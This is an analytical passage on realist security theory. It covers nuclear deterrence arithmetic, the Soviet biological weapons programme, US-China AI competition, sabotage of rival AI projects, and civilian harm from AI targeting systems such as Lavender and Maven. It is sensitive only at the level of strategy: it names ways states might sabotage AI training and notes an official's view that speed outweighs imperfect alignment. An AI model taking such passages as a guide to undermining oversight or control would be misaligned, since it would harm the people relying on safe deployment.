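Optimists can point out that people caught every one of these errors before a weapon went off, while pessimists can reply that a president with ten minutes to decide should not have to rely on an officer with a fast car. *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), a post on Arms Control Wonk, called the debate an unfair fight because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz has to be right every time. This is true of the claim that deterrence will never fail. But even if deterrence did fail, Waltz could still be right that nuclear weapons save lives, provided they had already prevented several world wars and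 the failure killed fewer people than those wars would have.

Waltz mostly measured the danger to states and to peace between them. He considered that one side in a civil war might fire a nuclear warhead at the other's stronghold, and called the result "a national tragedy", not an international one. He was right that the superpowers would probably have contained it, but the warhead would kill as many people in the stronghold as if a foreign army had fired it.

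### Counting expected deaths

One way to compare the two dangers is to multiply the yearly chance of each war by the number of people it would kill. The figures that follow are assumptions chosen to illustrate the method.

If there is a 0.1 per cent chance each year, while nuclear weapons exist, of a nuclear war that kills one billion people, the expected toll is one million deaths a year. If there would instead be a 1 per cent chance each year, without nuclear weapons, of a conventional great-power war that kills fifty million people, roughly as many as the Second World War did, the expected toll is half a million. On these assumptions, nuclear weapons make a great-power war ten times less likely but double the expected deaths.

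The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Expected deaths a year with nuclear weapons | Expected deaths a year without them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Yearly chance of nuclear war is 0.03% | 300,000 | 500,000 |
| Nuclear war kills 300 million | 300,000 | 500,000 |
| Yearly chance of conventional war is 3% | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Nuclear war kills five billion | 5,000,000 | 500,000 |

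Three of these four changes reverse the conclusion, and none is far-fetched. Xia and colleagues estimate five billion deaths from a war between the United States and Russia. A war that stopped after a few dozen warheads would kill far fewer than 300 million people.

Two wars on the scale of the world wars began in the 130 years between Napoleon's defeat in 1815 and the first atomic bomb, which suggests a yearly chance of about 1.5 per cent for a conventional war of that size. The chance of nuclear war is much harder to estimate from history, because two hostile countries have had the bomb only since 1949. If the yearly chance had been 0.1 per cent throughout, the world would have had a 93 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war. If it had been 1 per cent, the chance would still have been 46 per cent. The absence of nuclear war since 1949 therefore cannot rule out either figure,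 although the second implies ten million expected deaths a year if a nuclear war would kill a billion people.

The comparison also omits a risk from each column. Nuclear-armed states can still fight large conventional wars, so the first column should be somewhat higher. The second column should also be higher, perhaps by a lot, because nobody can abolish the knowledge of how to make a bomb. In a world without nuclear weapons, two great powers at war might race to rebuild them, and the winner might use them.

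In practice, governments choose how many nuclear weapons to keep and how ready to keep them for launch. Suppose that deep cuts would reduce the deaths in a nuclear war from one billion to 400 million. If the yearly chance of war stayed at 0.1 per cent, the cuts would save 600,000 expected lives a year. They would increase expected deaths only if they raised that chance above 0.25 per cent. If Waltz was right that the number of weapons matters little to deterrence, a realist should find such cuts fairly safe, provided that the remaining weapons could survive an attack. Taking missiles off high alert is harder to judge, because it gives officers more time to discover a false alarm but may leave some missiles easier to destroy.

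Expected deaths are still not the same as human security. The average treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a billion people as no worse than losing a million every year for certain, and many people would think the first much worse, because a society may not recover from it. The figure also does not show who dies. In a nuclear famine, many of the dead would live in countries that had no nuclear weapons and no part in the quarrel. That is one reason why many such countries support a treaty banning these weapons. (Testing and making the weapons has also killed people without any war.)

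Nuclear war also narrows the difference between protecting states and protecting people. Jervis thought that states could accept risks because they were harder to destroy than people. But a country that lost its hundred largest cities within hours might not survive as a state, so even a realist concerned only with the state's survival has strong reasons to care about accidents.

### The secret Soviet biological programme

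President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. Three years later the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. The treaty did not provide for inspectors. A government that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

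The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug manufacturer. Biopreparat and military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people and worked on turning anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons.

Realism explains a good deal of this. A laboratory that makes vaccines needs much the same equipment as one that makes weapons, so outsiders could hardly tell whether a programme was offensive or defensive. When neither side can check on the other, each has reason to fear being the only one that keeps its word. Ken Alibek, a senior official of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he visited American sites and saw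 no offensive programme. Nixon's concession had been real, but it did little to reassure people in Moscow because they could not verify it.

Fear is a weaker explanation of what the weapons were for. A weapon deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, and the Soviet government kept its biological weapons secret. It already had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads for deterrence. The military may have wanted biological weapons for use in a war that had already begun. Scientists also had a reason to support the program. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov helped persuade the leadership to invest in modern biology by stressing its military uses, which brought money to a field that Soviet ideology had badly damaged.

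In early April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city of more than a million people. At least 66 people died. According to Alibek, workers had removed a filter and nobody had replaced it. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records.

Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid tissue samples from the victims. In 1993 they and their colleagues published an examination of 42 cases, which showed that the victims had breathed the spores in. The next year Matthew Meselson and colleagues mapped where the victims had been on 2 April, when the wind was blowing away from the city centre. Most had been in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres downwind from the plant, and farm animals had died as far as fifty kilometres away. The team calculated that the plant might have released less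 than a gram of spores.

Secrecy probably added to the deaths, because local doctors took about a week to identify the disease and antibiotics work best when patients get them early. Sagan's argument about nuclear weapons applies here too, since a military organisation made a simple mistake and the state hid it from the people who most needed to know.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is easier to judge than the nuclear arsenals. A defender of nuclear weapons can weigh the wars they may have prevented against the risk they create. The Soviet government could not make that argument for its biological weapons, because it denied having them. The programme endangered Soviet citizens and gained the state little security, so a realist and an analyst of human security can both call it a failure. A smallpox leak could have been far worse than the anthrax leak, because smallpox spreads from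 person to person.

In 1992 President Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party's chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the leak, admitted that the military had caused it, and he ordered an end to the programme. Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to inspect one another's sites, but the visits stopped within a few years, before any foreign inspector had entered Russia's main military laboratories. The convention itself still has no inspectors. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the whole convention, arguing that inspectors would not catch determined cheats and might expose the secrets of drug companies and of its own defensive research.

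## Realist accounts of competition in AI

It is hard to tell how far the United States and China are arming against each other with AI, because a model trained for an army may also work for hospitals and banks. The data centre that trains it therefore needs no disguise, unlike Soviet biological weapons plants, which could pass for drug factories. Realists disagree about what either country should do.

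### Whether it is an arms race

Scharre thought in 2021 that competition in AI was not an arms race, because AI was a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, and armed forces were spending little on it. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. Private companies were spending far more, but mostly not on weapons. Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably met some of Wallace's other conditions for an arms race, since they were rivals of roughly comparable strength whose defence policies depended heavily on each other.

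Planned American spending has grown since then. For fiscal year 2027 the Trump administration requested $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, according to MeriTalk, or 4 per cent of the $1.45 trillion it wanted for the Pentagon. But $46 billion was for a multi-year effort to build a "sovereign AI arsenal". Without that, the share is 0.9 per cent, not far above Scharre's figure.

The request for drones and other autonomous systems rose faster. Funding for one small office would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, though only $1 billion of that was in the base budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). Task & Purpose reports that part of the increase comes from unmanned programmes that the office would take over from across the department. The increase is roughly fourfold when measured from a fairer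 starting point, the $13.4 billion that the Pentagon requested for autonomy the year before, as reported in Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*.

In its 2027 budget the U.S. Government asked for a 44 per cent increase in total defence spending, far above the 10 per cent that Wallace associated with arms races, but Congress may not approve it. The government hoped to get $350 billion of the total through reconciliation, a procedure that avoids the usual 60-vote requirement in the Senate. Beinart (2026) reports in *Coons* that Senator Chris Coons, a senior Democrat on defence spending, thinks Congress has run out of time to use reconciliation and will approve a total closer to $1 trillion. Congress approved about that much for 2026, so the increase could almost vanish. China announced rises of 7.2 per cent in each of 2023, 2024 and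 2025, which is above Wallace's normal rate but below his 10 per cent threshold.

Spending figures would also have failed to reveal the *Dreadnought* race, where the important change was how fast navies replaced their ships. By that standard, the United States looks much more like it is racing. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, adopted a strategy for "military AI dominance". Pete Hegseth, its secretary, ordered officials to get the newest commercial models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release. He created a board that can waive any requirement not set by law, and told the department to buy AI only on terms that allow "any lawful use". One of the strategy's first seven projects will develop AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to attacking a target.

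Hegseth called the competition an "AI arms race" and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means that an AI system pursues the goals people intend. The US Navy has since adopted the same trade-off, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. Scharre had warned about such haste. Under schedule pressure, the developers of the V-22 aircraft ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic problem that later caused a crash, killing nineteen people.

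Evidence that each side is reacting to the other is thinner. Hegseth names no rival country in his memo, at least outside its classified annexes, and he attributes the race to the pace of commercial innovation in America. The Chinese government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs. China's Diffusion Model* (2026) describes how China uses state-directed projects, competitions and procurement to turn civilian AI into military capability. It presents the American projects as an attempt to spread AI just as widely through a military without comparable central control. Both armed forces clearly want AI, and each has the other in mind, so this is a race in quality. It is much less clear that either would slow down if the other did.

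### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China has joined the contest to build superintelligence. They see little of the secrecy and control over technology of the nuclear arms race, and no public sign that Beijing is trying to build superintelligence first. They quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors probably believe the story, while others work for technology companies that would gain from lighter regulation, much as Krupp gained from German fears of the British navy.

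The American government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. It has repeatedly loosened its controls on exports of advanced chips, and it allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. It would be very unlikely to allow such sales if it were convinced that the first country to build superintelligence would rule the world.

China's public silence is weak evidence, though, because a government that was behind and wanted to catch up quietly would also say little. Some Chinese companies are more open. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named artificial superintelligence as the ultimate goal. He was speaking for a company, but American AI companies also began with private ambitions and later won government support.

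Rosato would think it nearly useless to ask about China's present intentions, since they could change by the time the technology arrived. A defensive realist would give those intentions more weight. In the 1950s Congress paid for extra B-52s to match Soviet bombers that did not exist. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, American politicians wrongly believe that an AI race with China has already begun, and the United States might now make a worse mistake by frightening China into one.

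### A technology that is hard to count

Jervis argues that the security dilemma is worst when weapons for attack and defence look alike and attack has the advantage. AI clearly meets the first condition. An army can use the same language model to schedule deliveries and to choose targets, and satellite photographs can't show which it is doing.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree on much but agree that verifying limits on AI is a serious problem. Sarah Kreps points out that the important advances are in datasets, code and private computer clusters, which outsiders cannot easily inspect. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where inspections thorough enough to catch cheating would also reveal military and commercial secrets, so governments would not allow them.

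Chips are easier to count than software. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, notes that only a few companies make the most advanced ones, which lets governments estimate how much computing power a rival has. But a country can run a data centre on someone else's territory, and a better algorithm gets more out of the same chips. Counting chips is also a bit like counting German shipyards before 1914, which would have shown how much Germany could build but not whether it was building battleships or liners.

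Vaynman and Volpe want to make military AI visibly different from the civilian kind. Leading states and companies would form a cartel and agree on markers such as watermarks or special hardware. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid being shut out of large markets. This would move AI towards the less dangerous half of Jervis's table. But an army planning a surprise could use an unmarked civilian model, so the agreement would still need verification.

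Rivals who cannot measure each other's strength may both expect to win a war. American attachés badly overestimated the German air force in 1939, even though aircraft are large and can be photographed. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy had already broken into its computers. It would then overestimate its own forces as well as misjudge the enemy's.

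AI's effect on the balance between attack and defence is less certain. It may help attackers invent new biological weapons or break into networks, but defenders can use it to find and repair flaws in those networks. Scharre was more worried about speed. Robert Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, had asked what the United States should do if a competitor handed decisions to machines that were faster than people, even if the machines decided badly. An army that waits for human approval might lose, so its commanders would feel pressure to automate too. Both sides could then end up with less control over the fighting and no advantage.

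Financial markets have had a similar problem. High-speed automated trading has contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators responded by requiring exchanges to halt trading automatically when prices move too fast, but no regulator can order two armies to stop in the same way.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, said that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The companies had told the American government first. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and saw no immediate threat to the public. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed, after a briefing from the Americans,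 that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

A government that knows of such a weakness can replace its own vulnerable systems, and it may also be able to read other countries' messages. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer standards, which the weaknesses do not affect. This was a defensive step, but a government that meant to exploit the weaknesses would also take it, to protect itself before its rivals caught up. Because the NSA both secures American communications and intercepts foreign ones, officials in Beijing could infer very little about American intentions from its warning.

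In the longer term, defence should have the advantage, because sound replacements already exist and will protect everyone who has switched to them. Until then, attackers may have an opening against whoever is slow to switch, and intelligence agencies can record encrypted messages now in the hope of reading them later. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own switch to the first half of 2027, but many governments and companies will take longer. Because the opening will soon close, a state that can use it has some reason to hurry, which is a mild form of Jervis's problem of timing.

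Announcing the discovery was a small act of restraint. An attacker gains most when the victims suspect nothing, and the two companies warned everyone, including America's rivals. In Kydd's terms, the announcement was informative because the companies gave up something of military value. However, it revealed more about the companies than about Washington. Other countries also still do not know which algorithms to replace first.

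The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their research in cryptography and to confine further work to a small team. Chinese officials could see the request as sensible caution or as an attempt to keep a monopoly. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), opposes slowing the research because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Two companies made such discoveries separately, which supports her argument and fits Huntington's view that rivals in a race over quality tend to stay roughly level.

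### Racing for a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States should compete fiercely to stay ahead. One of his fears, as Rendall and colleagues report, was that superintelligence could make a totalitarian government permanent. An American lead would guard against this and provide more time. He thought Washington could "cash in" part of a healthy lead by doing extra work on safety, and then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

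The time available for safety work depends on how long the lead lasts. Suppose the United States is twelve months ahead and spends six of them on safety. If Chinese spies steal research that would have taken China five months, one month of the lead remains. A longer lead would leave more time for safety work and more margin for theft, but the harder the United States pushes for one, the more reason China has to hurry or to steal.

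Rendall and colleagues find other gaps in Aschenbrenner's argument. He seems to assume that China would not attack while it still had a chance of stopping the United States. His argument also depends on China either accepting an American safety regime under pressure or losing a confrontation without inflicting more harm than Americans could bear. Rendall and colleagues add that a monopoly on superintelligence could help an American leader become a dictator.

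Offensive realism explains equally well why Americans and the Chinese would each want the lead, since a strategist in Beijing who shared Aschenbrenner's forecast would have the same reasons to race. Realism does not give anyone else a reason to prefer an American victory. That part of the case depends on a judgement about democracy and dictatorship, which may well be right but which structural realists usually leave out.

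### Submarines, mobile missiles and decoys

China has nuclear weapons, so even a long American lead in AI would bring dominance only if AI could neutralise those weapons. Some analysts fear that it could, by finding submarines and mobile launchers or by making missile defences that intercept every missile. A state that could do either might attack without fearing retaliation.

Fearon, in his contribution to Kreps and colleagues, expects countermeasures to defeat both disarming first strikes and missile defences. A disarming strike needs thousands of sensors, missiles and people to work correctly at once, and nobody can rehearse it against the real target. The defender can add decoys, move its launchers at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If missile submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, Russia could put them in Lake Baikal and the United States could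 use Lake Superior. If missile defence became perfect, a desperate state could smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities or send them by sea.

To see why a disarming strike is so difficult, suppose a country has 100 nuclear missiles, each on its own launcher, and each launcher's chance of surviving does not depend on what happens to the others.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Missiles likely to survive | Chance that none survives |
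|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 missiles would still probably face retaliation. But the defender may find these odds alarming, because better sensors have raised the attacker's chance of destroying every missile from almost zero to more than one in three. The odds also assume that the launchers would survive or fail independently, which may not be true. One cyberattack on the command system could stop all 100 missiles, at least for a while, which is why Fearon strongly emphasizes isolating these systems.

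If Fearon is right, an economic boom driven by AI would not let one nuclear power conquer another. He considers North Korea quite secure against invasion, even though it has a tiny economy and about 2 per cent of China's population. He compares conventional conflict to wrestling, where the stronger side can throw the weaker, and a nuclear confrontation to an auction, where the sides bid by accepting more risk and the side that cares most may win.

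Critics can answer that Fearon sets limits on a technology nobody has seen. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon replies that if AI may do anything, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build it first would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such power. This reply does not show that the limits exist, but it is a good answer to Aschenbrenner. His argument requires superintelligence to be powerful enough to overturn nuclear deterrence but controllable enough for Washington to use.

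The more practical objection is that countermeasures are also dangerous. Fearon accepts that missiles that no longer need contact with their commanders after launch would be dangerous, and that a race to restore deterrence would be expensive and risky. He still thinks a deliberate first strike is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will fire first. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe a rival can do, so a false belief that China's submarines had become detectable could be as dangerous as a true one.

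### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different way to prevent a monopoly in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that if one state bid aggressively for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals could start by spying on it, then secretly interfere with the training of its models, and finally attack its data centres with cyberweapons or bombs. A state that expected this would have little reason to make the attempt. Hendrycks and his co-authors called this situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

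The proposal appeals to realists because it requires neither trust nor a treaty. It assumes only that states will refuse to let a rival gain overwhelming power, as they often have.

Threatening to attack a rival's AI research works less well as a deterrent than threatening nuclear retaliation. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim retaliates afterwards, whereas a government trying to stop a rival from building superintelligence would have to act before the breakthrough, based on its own judgement of how close the rival was. Suppose that in any year there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is on the verge of superintelligence, and that spies would detect this 80 per cent of the time but raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of other years. About 70 per cent of all alarms would then be false. A government that acted on every alarm would mostly be attacking ordinary research, but if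 it waited for certainty it might act too late.

Sabotage may also fail. The Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010, wrecked perhaps a thousand Iranian centrifuges and delayed the nuclear programme without ending it. A company can keep copies of a trained model in several places and restart its work after an attack. Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether cyberattacks would be enough. If they were not, the remaining option would be to bomb the data centres.

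Countries have bombed nuclear facilities in Iraq and Iran, but unlike China and the United States, neither could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

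Covert sabotage carries less risk of immediate war, but it weakens deterrence in another way. Mueller points out that a state cannot easily punish an attack if it does not know who carried it out. Secrecy would also make sabotage hard to tell from an accident, so a laboratory accident during a crisis over Taiwan might look like a Chinese or American attack.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can reply that sabotage need not succeed every time, because a government unsure whether its project would survive might prefer to bargain. This seems a reasonable argument for keeping the option of sabotage, and especially the espionage it involves, since better information about a rival would also reduce false alarms, but it is a weaker argument for relying on the threat of sabotage to keep the peace.

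### Restraint

Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States avoid provoking a race in the first place. Two of their reasons are ordinary realist ones. (The third is that people might lose control of the AI itself.)

If the United States starts a race to superintelligence, it may lose despite its lead. If China is not racing now, an American sprint could turn a competitor with limited aims into one determined to win. Germany similarly built a fleet to make Britain more cautious, but instead turned the British navy against it.

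A race could also cause a war. Governments short of time in a crisis might hand more decisions about nuclear weapons to machines. Several governments have promised to keep humans in control of these weapons, but a weaker state that was falling behind might want something like the "dead hand" system that the Soviet Union built to help launch its missiles if its leaders were dead. A state that expects to be at a rival's mercy soon might also start a preventive war. Most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims, so a race would add to an already high risk of war there.

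Rendall and colleagues think preventive war is unlikely at present because leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction will not start a war to stop it. This safety would disappear if leaders began to believe what AI developers tell them.

An offensive realist would object that restraint depends on the rival also holding back, and that nobody can check this. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty worked partly because missile defences needed large radars that satellites could see. AI has no exact equivalent, but Brundage suggests that tracking advanced chips might serve instead. Each side would account for how it used most of its chips, and inspectors would try to keep the unaccounted remainder, which he calls "dark compute", too small to matter. The technology for this is not ready, and the method might miss a breakthrough that needed few chips.

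The United States could practice some restraint without inspectors. It could protect its laboratories from spies, keep its nuclear forces hard to destroy, and continue developing AI without announcing that it intends to dominate anyone. This policy would prove little about US intentions because the United States would give up little, but it would at least stop giving China's generals an argument for a larger budget.

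### Whether faster progress would bring clarity

Kreps disagrees with the usual assumption that a slower race is safer. She places the greatest danger in the period before AGI arrives, when everyone expects a transformation but nobody knows how far the others have got. Nuclear weapons went through a similar period from 1945 to 1962, with crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If uncertainty makes rivals miscalculate, getting through this period quickly should make miscalculation less likely.

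Kreps also thinks AGI could help governments understand one another. It could simulate how a blockade might affect a rival's economy or how a rival's generals might interpret a military exercise. If rivals used similar models and got similar answers, they would at least have a common starting point for diplomacy. Kreps acknowledges that they might also make the same mistakes.

Kreps's argument depends heavily on the assumption that governments can follow one another's progress through published tests, the amount of computing power in use and similar signs. She admits that a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides may suffer for it, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A race gives each side more reason to hide its progress. The cryptographic discoveries came from models that Anthropic and OpenAI had not released, and outsiders learned of the results only because the companies chose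 to announce them.

Kreps's argument for speed also depends on her timeline. Writing in 2025, she expected full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, which would mean a long, tense period of uncertainty. Brundage, in the same collection, expected that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable task that a computer can do better and more cheaply than people. If he is nearer the truth, the uncertain period will be short whatever anyone does, and going faster would mostly remove time for testing systems and settling crises. Her case for speed is much weaker than her persuasive case for openness, which would help at any speed.

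### Realist premises and technological forecasts

Several of these claims rest only on anarchy, uncertainty about intentions and states' wish to survive, and would hold even if AI stopped improving. Governments will doubt a rival's promises about software they cannot inspect. They will fear a discovery that lets its owner read other people's messages, whatever the owner intends. A state that fears for its nuclear deterrent will spend heavily to restore it.

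The choice between racing, sabotage and restraint depends on forecasts as well.

| Policy | What must be true of the technology |
|---|---|
| Racing for a lead | Superintelligence is possible soon, the first state to build it gains a decisive advantage, and rivals cannot quickly steal or copy it |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Rivals can see a breakthrough coming and can stop it without starting a nuclear war |
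| Restraint | A state that comes second can still defend itself, or each side can see whether the other is racing |

Fearon's question about nuclear forces affects the answer most. In the Stag Hunt example, a peaceful state had to be more than 50 per cent sure of its rival before holding back, or 87.5 per cent sure if a rival who armed alone could conquer it. If the state thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence would make such a conquest possible, it needs to be about 62 per cent sure of its rival. If it puts that chance at 50 per cent, it needs to be 80 per cent sure. Two equally peaceful governments with the same opinion of each other could therefore choose differently because their engineers gave them different estimates of that chance. If a government also thinks that having superintelligence alone would be better than mutual restraint, no amount of trust is enough,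 because the game has become a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Offensive realists would say that even a 10 per cent chance of being conquered is a good reason to race. Glaser would answer that racing also risks war, and that a government should compare the two risks before deciding whether racing is the cautious choice.

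## What military AI does to people

Much of the realist debate about AI concerns superintelligence, which nobody has built. Armies already use simpler AI to help choose whom and what to attack. Its supporters say it spares civilians by making attacks more precise, while its critics say its main effect is to increase the number of attacks.

### How software turns data into a target

A decision-support system proposes targets, and a person approves or rejects them. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* follows an invented man called Christo through such a system, using only technology that armies already have. (Airwars is a British organisation that records civilian deaths in wars.)

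The army in the story is watching a town across the border. Software compares satellite images and flags twelve places that have changed, including a disused community centre that unmarked trucks have begun to visit. The army tracks every phone that comes near. One of them is Christo's, and a program translates a text message sent from it as containing the words "launching soon". The analyst on duty doesn't speak the dialect, and the human translator is unavailable.

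Another program scores residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the enemy army. Christo scores 7, just enough for the system to class him as an enemy soldier. About 30 per cent of his Facebook contacts are soldiers, he has phoned soldiers six times in two weeks, and cameras have recorded him near a base three times. Because the message sounded urgent, the analyst has three minutes to check this evidence, skips part of it and confirms the score. A drone then films four people loading boxes onto trucks. Software labels them men of military age from their size and gait, and the analyst recommends a strike before the trucks leave.

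Anyone with a brother in the army might have the same record as Christo, because they would phone their brother, befriend his comrades online and visit the base. A program that treated these as separate signs of guilt would count the family tie three times.

Even a fairly accurate program can flag mostly civilians, because most towns have far more civilians than fighters. Suppose a town of 100,000 people has 2,000 fighters, and a program flags 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the civilians. It will flag 1,800 fighters and 4,900 civilians. If reviewers then removed half the civilians and none of the fighters, civilians would still outnumber fighters on the list.

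Reviewers may remove far fewer than that. People tend to accept a machine's suggestions without checking them, which researchers call automation bias. A reviewer in a hurry may also look only at the evidence the system has collected. Commanders who want more targets can make this worse by allowing less time to review each one.

Drones with autonomous guidance create a similar problem in the last moments of an attack. A pilot normally steers a small attack drone by video, and enemy jamming often cuts the link as the drone gets close. With guidance software, the pilot marks a target and the drone keeps following the marked shape without a signal. The pilot has still chosen the target, but may be unable to call the drone off if a child walks up to the target. If the target is a car, the software may also switch to a similar one driving past. A drone that instead searches an area and attacks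 whatever looks like a military truck is an autonomous weapon system, and nobody checks beforehand whether the truck belongs to a soldier or a farmer.

### Target lists in Gaza

In April 2024 six Israeli intelligence officers described a system called Lavender to the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who reported their accounts in +972 Magazine. They said that early in the war in Gaza Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew it was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about five working weeks. With a 10 per cent error rate, about 3,700 of those people would be on the list by mistake.

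The officers also said that the army often bombed suspects in their homes, and that it allowed a strike on a junior militant to kill 15 or 20 civilians. If their account is accurate, that limit was set by commanders rather than by software.

The army replied that Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was a militant, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

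The officers were anonymous and the army has not released records of its reviews, so outsiders cannot tell how carefully people checked the names. The growth in the number of targets is better documented. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the army, said in 2023 that Israel used to find 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a newer AI system had produced 100 in a day.

### Short-range drones in Ukraine

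Short-range drones killed at least 395 civilians in Ukraine and injured 2,635 between February 2022 and April 2025, according to UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025). Monitors recorded 89 per cent of these casualties in Ukrainian-controlled territory. In July 2026, such drones killed 111 civilians and injured 710, according to UN figures in Frontliner's *The drone sees its target*. These were 27 per cent of all civilian casualties that month. Larger weapons often do more harm. In May, long-range missiles and drones caused 45 per cent of civilian casualties (UN News, 2026).

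Short-range drones are very precise because the pilot can watch the target almost until the drone explodes, but this precision protects civilians only if the person choosing the target wants to spare them. UN monitors documented attacks in which pilots deliberately hit people who were driving, cycling or walking, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's short-range drone strikes cause over 3,000 civilian casualties in Ukraine*. The Kyiv Independent also reported that half of the dead in front-line areas in March 2026 were elderly.

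These figures probably reflect the effects of cheap, accurate weapons more than those of AI, because human pilots fly most short-range drones. The monitors record the type of weapon, and wreckage may not show whether a pilot or software guided the drone over the last few hundred metres.

### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the two countries hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

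On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab, where teachers had just begun sending children home. Airwars (2026) identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. President Trump blamed Iran, and the Pentagon has not published its inquiry. But a UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was responsible and that the strike was a war crime (Le Poidevin, 2026).

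The school building had once been part of a neighbouring military base. A fence put up between 2013 and 2016 separated the two, according to The New York Times (2026), but American military intelligence still labelled the building a military target. One analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, according to a Bloomberg investigation cited in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

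Staff entered the site into Maven, which recommended it as a target for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that work on target lists that once took hours now took minutes, and that some users had expected Maven to flag out-of-date records, though it is unclear why. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says that another platform had alerts prompting users to re-verify old intelligence, but officers bypassed them for "expediency". If these accounts are right, people trusted Maven to catch outdated records when it did not, and they also overrode software that prompted them to check.

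AI may not have been the main cause. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that the attack was a failure of basic targeting practice, since images and initial intelligence are only a starting point. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data and there was no evidence its software was at fault. People made mistakes of this kind long before Maven. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

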